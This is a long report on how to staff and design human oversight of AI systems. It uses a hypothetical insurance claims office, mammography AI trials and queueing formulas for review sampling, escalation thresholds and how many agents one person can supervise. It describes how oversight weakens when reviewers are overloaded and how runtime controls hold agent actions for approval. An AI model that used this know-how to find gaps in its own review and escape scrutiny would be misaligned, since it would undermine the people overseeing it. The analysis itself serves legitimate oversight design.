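An AI agent may take dozens of actions on one task, few of them irreversible. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that the software around an agent can make it stop for approval at checkpoints, which govern how far it can decide and act independently. An agent working on a storm-damage claim could search the policy file and draft a letter without approval, because somebody can still discard the draft. It would need approval to send the letter or release the money, because those actions are harder to undo. There is also a case for approving the plan at the start, since Reid and colleagues note that early errors in a long plan compound over every later step. Sometimes a delay can make an action reversible. If payments leave the bank at five o'clock instead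 of instantly, reviewers have until then to stop one.

With escalation, the system decides most cases alone and passes a case to a person when it meets a stated condition. This uses reviewers' time well if the condition is good. In the Cardiff example, reviewers spend about 27 minutes for each error caught under escalation, compared with 100 minutes when they read everything. But 36 wrong drafts go out unreviewed each week, and flagged cases may have to wait for a reviewer.

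An office can escalate cases to a person based on the stakes or on how uncertain the system is. A rule that escalates every refusal, every injury and every payment over £10,000 works even if the system's confidence doesn't indicate when it is wrong. A rule based on confidence needs that indication to be reliable, and Ahuja's tests showed how unreliable it can be. It seems sensible to start with stakes and add confidence only after testing it on the office's own cases.

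Breast screening provides good evidence on what flags miss, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening overlooked. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a system that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, but the upgrade still improved flagging only for the cancers that radiologists already caught. An insurer that tests its flags only against errors its handlers have found could likewise overestimate how well the flags catch the errors handlers miss.

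Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more errors, but each extra review tends to find fewer. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, an AI system flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%, for an additional human review. Readers recalled 55 of the women for further tests and found 11 cancers. A simulation with a stricter threshold flagged 896 cases and would have found 10 of the 11, so the additional 449 reviews found one cancer. That may well be worth the effort for cancer, particularly since readers went through about 90% of the flagged cases at least as quickly as a routine mammogram. They dismissed over half of the flags after looking at the woman's earlier images. A claims handler would need the customer's history on the screen to dismiss a false alarm as quickly.

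People can also game fixed rules. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that adversaries who learn which cases receive little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold. If an insurer never reviews claims under £500, dishonest claimants will learn to claim £490. Random checks below the threshold make this riskier and also show the insurer which cases its flags miss.

### Sampling and review after the fact

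To estimate how often a system is wrong, an office can draw outputs at random, have someone review them carefully, and record the errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no error is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. An office that checks 299 outputs and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, though not that it is zero.

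Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the number of outputs a reviewer must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The exact figures are 36 outputs for an error rate of 8% and 2,995 for 0.1%. They assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If she catches only 75%, the office needs 398 outputs instead of 299 for the same chance of finding one at a 1% error rate. The required sample hardly depends on how many outputs the system produces, so a large system needs only a small share of its outputs reviewed. An insurer with a million claims a week needs about 30 hours of review, roughly the same as one with ten thousand.

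However, sampling protects very few of the people affected. Suppose Cardiff reviews 10% of its drafts before payment and catches 75% of the errors in them. It would then catch 7.5% of all errors. In an average week, reviewers would correct about 7 wrong drafts, and the other 89 would reach claimants. The review would not help a claimant outside the sample whose claim the system wrongly refuses, although future claimants may benefit if the office finds the cause and fixes it. An insurer that relies on a 10% sample should not tell its customers that a person checks each decision.

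The same sample measures the system's error rate fairly well. Cardiff's reviewers would find about 7 errors in a normal week, and about 14 if the error rate doubled. Random variation could produce 10 or 11 without any change in the system, so the manager needs a rule, set in advance, for when to investigate and when to stop the system. Random sampling is a poor defence against rare, disastrous errors. If one draft in 10,000 contained such an error, Cardiff would produce about six of them a year, and a 10% sample would more likely than not miss them all. The office would have to identify the conditions that could produce these errors and escalate every case that meets them, or restrict what the system may do.

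The sample also has to be random. In Faas and colleagues' study of university tutors, a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating. Such a filter is good for finding problems, but conversations picked because they look interesting can't be used to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong. An office could let reviewers choose some of their cases and draw the rest at random, as long as it calculates the error rate only from the random ones.

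Most sampling happens after the output has taken effect, but reviewers can also read every output afterwards. For example, the system pays a claim and logs what it did and why, and a reviewer reads the log that evening or the following week. Faas and colleagues expect this sort of oversight to become more common because it scales better than watching a system live. It can also catch errors that nobody could have seen earlier, because by then the claimant may have complained, or a repair invoice may show that the damage was twice what the system estimated.

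Whether it is acceptable to review a decision after it takes effect depends mostly on what happens before the review. If the system underpays a claim by £40, a correction and an apology the next day put most of it right. If it refuses to pay for emergency accommodation, a correction the next day comes after the family has had to find somewhere to spend the night. Money paid to the wrong person can in theory be recovered, but this takes staff time and often fails. An office that reviews afterwards should therefore estimate how quickly each sort of error becomes hard to undo, and review within that period.

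### Two independent reviewers

In independent double review, two people examine the same case without seeing each other's decision, and a third person or a discussion settles any disagreement. If two Cardiff reviewers each missed 25% of errors and their misses were independent, only 6.25% of errors would get past both. That would leave 6 wrong decisions a week uncaught instead of 24. Review hours would double to 240, not counting time spent settling disagreements.

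Two reviewers' misses are never fully independent in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 mammograms from Denmark, where two radiologists read each examination and arbitration settles disagreements. Of the cancers that came to light within two years, the first reader detected 63.7% and double reading detected 73.9%. If the second reader had been equally good and fully independent, both would have missed only 13% of cancers, and detection could have reached about 87%. Double reading therefore achieved less than half of the possible gain. Arbitration accounts for some of the shortfall, since it can overrule a reader who was right, but many of the missed cancers were probably invisible or very faint to both readers.

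An AI draft can also pull two reviewers towards the same wrong answer, so at least one of them should read the file before the draft. An office could also choose a second reviewer with different knowledge, such as a nurse for an injury claim. Given the cost, double review makes sense mainly for the few decisions where an error would be serious and easy to miss.

### How long each review should take

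A manager who has chosen which outputs to review still has to decide how long to spend on each. Bartolucci and Vivo offer a simple model of this. After *r* minutes of review, the share of errors that the reviewer has missed is

*e*^(−κ*r*)

where κ measures how quickly she finds them. The share falls fast at first, because obvious mistakes turn up early, and then more and more slowly.

Cardiff's reviewers miss 25% of errors after 6 minutes, so κ is about 0.231 per minute, which means every 3 minutes of review halves the errors that remain. If the manager cut reviews from 6 minutes to 3, reviewers would catch 50% of errors instead of 75%, and the number escaping each week would double from 24 to 48.

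To find the best length, the manager needs to know how much harm an escaped error does. It causes the insurer 90 minutes of rework. Suppose it also does the claimant harm equivalent to 400 minutes of staff time, or £200 at £30 an hour. The total harm is then equivalent to 490 minutes. The last two columns of the table add the review hours to the weekly harm from escaped errors, measured in staff time.

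| Minutes per review | Errors that escape each week | Review hours | Total hours, counting rework only | Total hours, counting harm to claimants too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 0 | 144 | 784 |
| 3 | 48 | 60 | 132 | 452 |
| 6 | 24 | 120 | 156 | 316 |
| 9 | 12 | 180 | 198 | 278 |
| 12 | 6 | 240 | 249 | 289 |

The exact optimum comes from minimising the cost per claim,

*r* + 0.08 × *e*^(−κ*r*) × *L*

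where *L* is the cost of an escaped error in minutes. Another minute of review is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute of expected loss. The two are equal at

*r* = ln(0.08 × κ × *L*) / κ

Raising *L* from 90 to 490 lengthens the best review from about 2.2 minutes to about 9.5 and cuts the number of wrong decisions that get through each week from about 58 to about 11. The AI system and the reviewers are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from whose losses the manager counts.

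Given the first result, a manager who cared only about staff hours would now ask for a quick skim instead of abolishing review. The skim brings the total down from 144 hours to about 131. The office could then truthfully say that a person looks at every draft, although reviewers would miss 60% of the errors. Short review times may be what to expect from an office that leaves its customers out of the calculation.

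A manager can use the formula in reverse to work out how large a loss from an escaped error would justify an existing review time. Cardiff's 6 minutes are optimal only if the total loss equals about 216 minutes of staff time, of which 126 minutes, or £63, represents harm to the claimant. Someone at the insurer ought to decide whether £63 is fair. It is surely too low for a wrongful refusal after a house fire and too high for a small overpayment, so the two should not get the same review. Each doubling of the total loss justifies another 3 minutes of review.

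The likelihood of an error matters as much as its consequences. Suppose Cardiff can identify 200 complicated claims with an error rate of 30%, while the other 1,000 have an error rate of 3.6%. That still makes 96 errors. If reviewers spend 12 minutes on each complicated claim and 4.8 on each of the rest, they use the same 120 hours but miss about 16 errors instead of 24. The example assumes reviewers are equally good at both sorts of claim, which they may not be, but it shows why an office should consider redistributing its review time before asking for more.

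The curve is a theoretical assumption that Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit to data, and the results are too sensitive to κ for a manager to rely on them to the minute. An office could estimate its own curve by giving reviewers drafts with known errors and different amounts of time. The full version of the model also includes errors that no amount of review will catch. For example, if a forged invoice matches everything else in the file, the reviewer needs to telephone the repair firm to detect it. Where many errors are like that, the office should spend its money on better evidence instead of longer reviews. Careful review may also catch the most serious errors first, in which case the errors that escape are less serious than average and the last few minutes of review are worth less.

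Reviewers also adjust how closely they review when they are busy. Bartolucci and Vivo give reviewer time a price that rises with the queue, because each minute spent on one draft delays the others. If that price doubles, the best review time in the Cardiff example falls from 9.5 minutes to 6.5, and the number of errors that escape review doubles to about 21. If the office counts only its own rework, the same price increase reduces the best review time from 2.2 minutes to zero.

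The model also includes a risk threshold below which a reviewer passes a draft without checking it. In one of its numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then pass drafts that have a one-in-four chance of being wrong, just when checking matters most. This is rational for a team trying to clear its queue, so telling reviewers to be more careful will not change it much. A manager can set a minimum review time for serious decisions and let the less serious ones wait, or slow the AI system down.

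### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has the best test of a redesigned review workflow. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which effectively doubles the labour even though the vast majority of examinations are negative (Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). A Swedish trial called MASAI, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI risk scores could show which mammograms needed a second reader.

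Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but they saw the system's marks around suspicious areas only after reading the images and turning the marks on. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, and people always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

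Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They also found more cancers, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000). The two groups had almost the same number of false alarms, 772 and 765.

Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not necessarily an improvement. Interval cancers are a better test, because they include the cancers that screening should have found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the data were compatible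 with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. But the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

The radiologists do not seem to have simply deferred to the AI. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of this group. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision if false alarms are to be kept down. It also shows that much skilled work remains after the AI has sorted the cases.

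The trial introduced sorting of the examinations and marks on the images together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from each. The scores may also have helped. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed them to radiologists, hoping the radiologists would be more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. In another setting, a low score might make people careless. The 44% workload saving counts readings, not minutes, so the saving in hours is smaller if the examinations that still get two readers take longer than average.

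In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, gives several reasons why the results may not transfer even to other screening programmes. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and eleven of the sixteen read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Swedish programmes also already recall few women, and the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness.

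Results from other countries are mostly encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark, while reading fell by a third, and from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither study randomised the women, so other differences may explain part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* identified three prospective trials, including MASAI, and advises against using their pooled result because each tested a different workflow. One of the other two trials replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers, compared with 29% more in MASAI.

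The gap is wider for an office like Cardiff. The Swedish radiologists examined the original images and formed a view before they saw the AI's marks, whereas claims handlers start from a finished draft. The trial also cut most examinations from two readers to one. Cardiff has one reviewer per claim, so the same reduction there would leave most claims with no reviewer, which MASAI did not test. Studies of past images have explored removing the human reader from some scans. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study in which sending radiologists only the high-risk scans could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. But such studies cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw only high-risk scans.

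A much larger trial, called EDITH, began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), adds that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and the health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present method. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

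## Calculating how many reviewers are needed

The Cardiff claims office has 120 hours of review and 36 hours of rework each week, or 156 hours in all. To calculate how many reviewers it needs, the manager has to work out how many hours each reviewer actually has for this work, then add enough spare time to stop claims piling up in a busy week.

### From hours to people

The *Staffing Workbook* (2005) from APCO, an American association of emergency-call officials, shows how to calculate the hours a full-time employee is available to work. In its example, a call taker is contracted for 2,080 hours a year. Subtracting 144 hours for leave and public holidays, 37 for sickness, and 219 for lunch and breaks leaves 1,680. The example subtracts nothing for training or meetings, though APCO warns that training left out of the calculation will probably not happen.

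Suppose a Cardiff reviewer has a contract for 37.5 hours a week. Averaged over the year, leave and public holidays take 5 of them, sickness 1, breaks 2.5, meetings 2 and training 2, so she has 25 left. The office then needs

156 / 25 = 6.24 people,

all of them busy every minute. Utilisation is the total human work arriving (review and rework) divided by the hours available for it, so these people would be at 100%. To run at 80%, the office needs

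156 / (0.8 × 25) = 7.8 people,

or 8 in practice. This assumes that they do nothing else in their 25 hours. If handlers also work phone shifts and have only 10 hours a week for claims, the office needs 20 of them.

Health services have staffed clinics in a similar way for decades. WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition* sets a time standard for each part of a health worker's workload and uses the total to calculate how many staff are needed. Several countries were using the method by the late 1990s.

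The manager should repeat the calculation for each group of reviewers whose work the others can't do. If only two of Cardiff's eight reviewers can judge injury claims, and those claims bring 60 hours of work a week, the two have only 50 hours a week to do it. They will fall further behind every week, even though the office as a whole is at 78% of capacity.

For some oversight, staffing depends on the hours the system runs rather than the volume of work. If somebody must always be on duty to shut down a system that runs day and night, that post takes 168 hours a week, or 6.7 people at 25 hours each. Staff also leave. The emergency centres in APCO's survey lost an average of 17% of their employees a year, and at that rate a team of eight would lose one or two. Since a new reviewer takes time to train, the office has to recruit before the vacancy appears or be short-staffed for part of each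 year.

### Why reviewers need spare time

A team at 100% utilisation cannot catch up after a busy week. Suppose a storm brings Cardiff 1,000 extra claims, which add 130 hours of review and rework. Eight reviewers, with 44 spare hours a week between them, would clear the extra work in about three weeks, while seven reviewers, with 19 spare hours, would need almost seven weeks.

| Reviewers | Hours available | Utilisation | Congestion factor | Weeks to clear 1,000 extra claims |
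|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 | 104% | No limit | Never |
| 7 | 175 | 89% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 200 | 78% | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 225 | 69% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 250 | 62% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The congestion factor comes from the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the early 1930s for the average time a case waits before anyone starts on it. In words, the average wait is a congestion factor times a variability factor times the average time a case takes. In symbols,

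*W* = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *S*

where ρ is utilisation, *S* is the average time the team takes to deal with a case, and *c*² measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). If every case takes equally long, *c*² is zero.

The congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Going from 80% to 90% gets an eighth more work out of the same people but more than doubles the wait. Cases arrive unevenly, and reviewers use idle time to catch up after a cluster. At 95% they have hardly any idle time, so each cluster is still in the queue when the next one arrives.

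The formula doesn't show that 80% is the right target. An office whose claims can safely wait a week might run at 90%, and one with urgent cases may need to run well below 80%. Large teams can also be busier than small ones for the same average wait. In APCO's tables, callers wait an average of 30 seconds both in a centre with 10 call takers and in one with 50. The figures are consistent with calls of about four minutes, which would keep the 10 call takers busy about 76% of the time and the 50 busy about 92%. But when one call taker is missing, the average wait rises to 83 seconds in the small centre and only 50 seconds in the large one.

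*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces a rule of thumb for this effect to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. In a large team, the number of spare staff needs to grow only with the square root of the workload. An office with four times Cardiff's work would need about twice as many spare people, so roughly 29 reviewers in total instead of 32. An insurer with several small review teams might therefore gain by combining them, if the reviewers are qualified for each other's cases.

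### How AI can shorten the work and lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to work done with AI. In their model, cases arrive at random and wait for one team, which handles each by hand or with an AI draft. A case handled with AI takes a fixed review time, plus rework if an error gets past the reviewer. Most of these cases are quick, but a few take very long. Using AI may therefore lower the average handling time while raising its relative variability, *c*², and the wait depends on both.

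In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a case takes an hour by hand, and the time varies little (*c*² = 0.10). With AI, review takes half an hour, but 15% of cases contain an error that escapes review and causes rework averaging 2 hours 20 minutes. The average time per case falls by 15%, to 51 minutes, while *c*² rises to 1.25. If a case arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. Cases wait longer on average, even though the team spends less time on them, because everything that arrives during a long piece of rework queues behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the "variance wedge".

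The comparison reverses when the team is busy. At 0.9 cases an hour, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI, because the manual team is so close to its limit that even a small saving in average time matters a lot. The two methods break even at about 0.76 cases an hour. In general, AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + *c*ₐ²)/(1 + *c*ₕ²) < (*H*/*A*)² × (1 − ρₐ)/(1 − ρₕ)

where *H* and *A* are the average human time per case by hand and with AI, and the subscripts h and a mark the values for each method. The left side is how much more the AI-assisted times vary. The right side is how much extra variation the queue can tolerate, and it grows with the time saved and with how overloaded the manual team was.

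AI cuts Cardiff's time per claim from 30 minutes to 7.8, so the office's queue would shorten if it kept all its staff. But a manager will probably want to cut the team, and an office that cuts staff in proportion to the hours saved should expect a slower queue. At 80% utilisation, 600 hours of manual work takes 30 people, and with AI the office needs 8. Even if all rework took exactly 90 minutes, *c*² would be 2.6 with AI. If manual times varied as little as in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, claims would wait about three times as long after the cut, although utilisation would barely change. Both waits are only a few minutes, but the calculation treats the team as one very fast reviewer and assumes that claims arrive steadily, so the ratio is more informative than the minutes.

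One remedy is to give rework to different people, or to do it at quiet times, so that a 90-minute complaint does not hold up fifteen 6-minute reviews. However, the people with complaints have already suffered from one mistake and may now wait longer. Two small teams also use their spare time less efficiently than one large team.

### Why overloaded reviewers check less

The longer the queue, the more each extra minute of review costs in delay. Bartolucci and Vivo call this cost θ. To keep the combined cost of delay and escaped errors as low as possible, the team should check a draft only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds

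θ / (κ*K*)

where *K* is the loss from an escaped error and κ is how quickly the reviewer finds errors, as in the miss-probability curve. The threshold therefore rises with the queue.

If review times stay the same, θ rises more than fivefold between 80% and 90% utilisation. When the manager counts harm to claimants, the best review time for an average Cardiff draft is about 9.5 minutes in a quiet week. It would fall to zero if θ became nine times as large.

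The effect can start long before a team is overloaded. In the example where risky drafts became more common, the threshold for checking tripled although utilisation rose only from 50% to 62%. The average wait rose from about 45 minutes to about 105 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo expect risk and congestion to rise together in practice too, for example at the end of a quarter, when legal or financial teams have more cases and more unusual ones. The model can also have more than one stable outcome, so the same team with the same work might settle into either careful review with a short queue or hurried review with a long one.

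Checking less is rational only for a team that cannot get more time, and it does not mean the staffing was right. Some evidence from patent offices suggests that less time makes reviewers more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

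### When AI relieves an overloaded team

If more work arrives than a team can do by hand, the backlog grows for as long as this continues. AI can stop the growth, but only if it meets the break-even rule (review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the case by hand) and the team uses it for enough cases. Bartolucci and Vivo give the smallest sufficient share as

(manual workload − capacity) / (manual workload − workload with AI)

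Suppose Cardiff has 20 handlers, who have 500 hours a week for claims that would take 600 hours by hand. The office then has to use AI for at least (600 − 500)/(600 − 156), or 22.5%, of its 1,200 claims, which is 270 claims. Utilisation at that share is still 100%. To lower utilisation to 80%, the office has to use AI for 45% of claims, or 540. If the AI route took 26 minutes a claim instead of 7.8, it would still be faster than handling a claim by hand, but the office would have 520 hours of work even if it used AI for every claim, so no share would be enough.

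Waits can still be long when the backlog isn't growing, because they also depend on how much the times vary. In the basic model, if using AI for more cases shortens the wait, using it for all of them shortens it most, and if it lengthens the wait, the team should use AI for as few cases as it can without becoming overloaded. This result depends on the model's assumption that all cases are alike. An office that can tell simple claims from complicated ones has good reason to use AI for only some of them.

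### What the model assumes and how to test it

Bartolucci and Vivo's results come from mathematics and simulation, with invented values for review times, error rates and rework. They show that AI can lengthen a queue while saving time, but not how often this happens. The model has one team with a fixed capacity, no separate senior reviewers, and cases that arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that AI quality never changes and that careful review makes missed errors rarer but no less serious.

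The last assumption may make AI look worse than it is. Clustered arrivals have the opposite effect, because they lengthen waits for any team. This matters if an AI system drafts overnight and reviewers receive a day's work at nine in the morning. Long waits can also create work, because customers who hear nothing call again. Counting rework as part of the original case makes little difference, even though complaints arrive weeks later. For Cardiff, treating rework as a separate job shortens the calculated wait by about a tenth.

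To test the model, an organisation would need to record when each case arrived, how long reviewers spent on it, and whether it came back, and to link any later work to the original case. It would need these records from before and after it introduced AI. The hardest quantity to estimate is *c*², because it depends on rare, long cases that may take months to appear.

A field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba provides some of the data needed for this calculation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Some of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and the others handled all requests themselves. The agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back about the same problem within seven days, but ratings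 fell substantially for the chats it was eligible to handle.

This is mild evidence against a large volume of returning work, at least in that setting. But the agent was eligible for fewer than 10% of chats, and the return rate doesn't measure how long the second chats took. A few very long ones could lengthen the queue without changing the rate much.

### Urgent escalations

An average wait of an hour may be fine for ordinary claims, but some AI actions need an answer within minutes. For these, the manager can use the Erlang C formula, which call centres have long used to find the chance that a caller has to wait. If *a* is the workload measured in people (arrivals per hour times hours per case) and *n* is the number of reviewers on duty, the chance is

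*P* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*)

Suppose the insurer also has an emergency line, where an AI agent arranges repairs and temporary housing. The agent escalates 12 requests an hour, and a reviewer needs 10 minutes for each, so *a* is 2. With three reviewers, *B* is (8/6) × 3 = 4, and the chance that a request has to wait is 4/(1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 44%. Suppose also that a decision is useful only if a reviewer starts on the request within 10 minutes.

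| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Not reached within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 4.4 minutes | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 52 seconds | 2.4% |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 12 seconds | 0.3% |

With three reviewers on duty, the average wait is well under the limit, but about one request in six waits longer than the limit. A manager who checks only the average will think that three are enough. Keeping four reviewers at their desks around the clock takes about 27 people on the payroll if each spends 25 hours a week at a desk.

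*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for controlling AI agents while they run, and argues that staffing and the escalation rule have to be set together. If the wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which an action can still be undone, the organisation must add people, change the rule, or block that type of action. If no reviewer can respond in time, the system should refuse the action by default. In Besanson's example, when an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the system holds the order for up to 600 seconds and cancels it if no manager has approved it by then.

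Letting actions go ahead when time runs out would remove human oversight exactly when reviewers are busiest. Refusing them by default makes the shortage of reviewers visible, because refused actions can be counted. With three reviewers, the emergency line would refuse about two actions an hour, which is good evidence that it needs a fourth reviewer.

Refusing an agent's action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A delayed purchase order usually does little harm, but a family with no roof needs somewhere to sleep. The effect also depends on the action. Blocking the agent from rejecting the family's request leaves the request open, whereas blocking it from booking a hotel leaves them without a room. The insurer could decide in advance that the agent may book one night up to a fixed price when nobody answers, and that everything beyond that waits for a person.

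Reducing escalations can help more than adding a reviewer. If the agent made half as many requests, three reviewers would miss about 1.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for four reviewers at the original rate. Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that trigger them, while keeping the checks in place. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models each escalation as taking labour to handle and adding delay for others, with the delay growing faster as the queue lengthens. A cautious rule that escalates everything may therefore leave urgent cases waiting behind trivial ones.

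A reviewer can respond within the time limit and still be too late. In the Alibaba experiment, workers preserved the quality of service when they took over because the AI had reached a technical limit. They did less well, and put in less effort, when the system escalated a chat because the customer was already frustrated. Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently. This assumption fails when a single event triggers many requests at once, as in a storm or a surge of robotaxi requests.

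### When the workload outgrows the team

A team that is large enough today may not be for long. Naito calculates when growth will exhaust its capacity. If capacity stays fixed, the time in years is

ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

where *s* is capacity divided by workload and *g* is the yearly growth of the workload. At 80% utilisation, capacity is 25% greater than the workload. If the workload grows by 50% a year, the team reaches its limit after ln(1.25)/ln(1.5) = 0.55 years, which is under seven months. It reaches 90% utilisation, where the congestion factor has more than doubled, after only three and a half. If recruiting and training a reviewer takes four months, the manager has to start before the queue gives any warning.

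Review load is the number of outputs times the time each takes to check, so smaller increases in both can produce growth of 50%. This happens if the AI produces 25% more outputs and each takes 20% longer to check. Naito developed the argument for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like, and notes that it may not apply where an institution controls its own caseload. An insurer is somewhere in between. Its customers have a limited number of accidents, but AI makes claims easier to file, and the insurer decides how many other jobs to give its AI agents.

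One response is to hire more reviewers. If the team in this example grew each year by 20% of its original size, it could keep up with the work for 12 months instead of under seven. Doubling the team immediately would add about 20 months. Each later doubling would add the same amount of time but cost twice as much as the one before. Hiring therefore works well for a single rise in workload but poorly for steady compound growth. Automatic checks also help. In an illustration from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the output gets checked.

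Another choice is to review less and openly accept the risk. Stopping all review would save Cardiff only 12 hours a week, because rework would take up most of the time saved. A better option is to exempt only the 1,000 simple claims, which have an error rate of 3.6%. That would save about 60 hours a week after the extra rework, and let through 27 more wrong decisions. Someone with the authority to accept those errors should approve the change in writing, and the office should keep checking a random sample of the simple claims in case their error rate rises.

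The organisation can also limit what the AI produces. Naito proposes capping review hours in each period, for example at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished work over to the next. The cap should be in hours because a limit on the number of submissions encourages people to make each one longer. The cap protects the quality of review, but it does not shorten the backlog unless the organisation also accepts less work.

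A limit therefore suits work the organisation chooses to create. If Cardiff has an AI agent searching closed files for overpayments, it can slow the agent to the pace at which reviewers can check its findings. It can't do the same with new claims, because customers are waiting and handling the claims without AI would take far longer. A cap there would make some claimants wait longer. But Naito argues that an overloaded institution rations review whatever it does, either under stated rules or through delay and declining scrutiny. With a visible backlog, the insurer can at least see that it is short of reviewers, whereas hurried approvals can hide the shortage until customers complain.

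## Setting how many AI agents one person supervises

Managers have argued for about a century over how many people one person can supervise. The British management writer Lyndall Urwick put the limit at five or six subordinates if their work interlocks. That condition matters as much as the number, because a supervisor can look after far more people when they do similar, separate jobs than when their decisions depend on one another.

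The number of AI agents is a poor guide to a supervisor's workload, because an agent that corrects postcodes counts the same as one that negotiates with repair firms. Microsoft reports that the number of active agents in its office software grew 15-fold in a year, but an agent counts as active if it was used on just one day, or ran once on its own, in 28 days. An employee with 20 active agents might spend an hour a month supervising them, or might have more supervision each day than she can finish. To decide how many agents one person should supervise, an organisation needs to know how often each agent needs a person's attention and for how long.

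### Calculating fan-out

Robotics researchers turned these two quantities into a formula in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person ignores it. Interaction effort, *I*, is roughly how long the person then has to spend on it. Each robot takes up *I*/(*N* + *I*) of the person's time, so the number of robots that would fill all of it is

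fan-out = (*N* + *I*)/*I* = *N*/*I* + 1

Suppose the Cardiff claims office uses AI agents that each take a storm-damage claim from start to finish. An agent works alone for 27 minutes, then needs a handler for 9 minutes. Each agent therefore takes up 9 of every 36 minutes, or a quarter of the handler's time, so she can supervise four agents, which is a fan-out of 4. While one agent works alone, she has time for three others, and the "plus one" in the formula counts the first agent.

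Suppose the 9 minutes cover only the agent's questions, and checking the finished claim takes another 9. The intervention then takes 18 minutes, and the fan-out falls to 27/18 + 1, or 2.5. An office that forgot to count the review would assign each handler four agents when she has time for only two.

| Minutes an agent works alone | Minutes per intervention | Fan-out |
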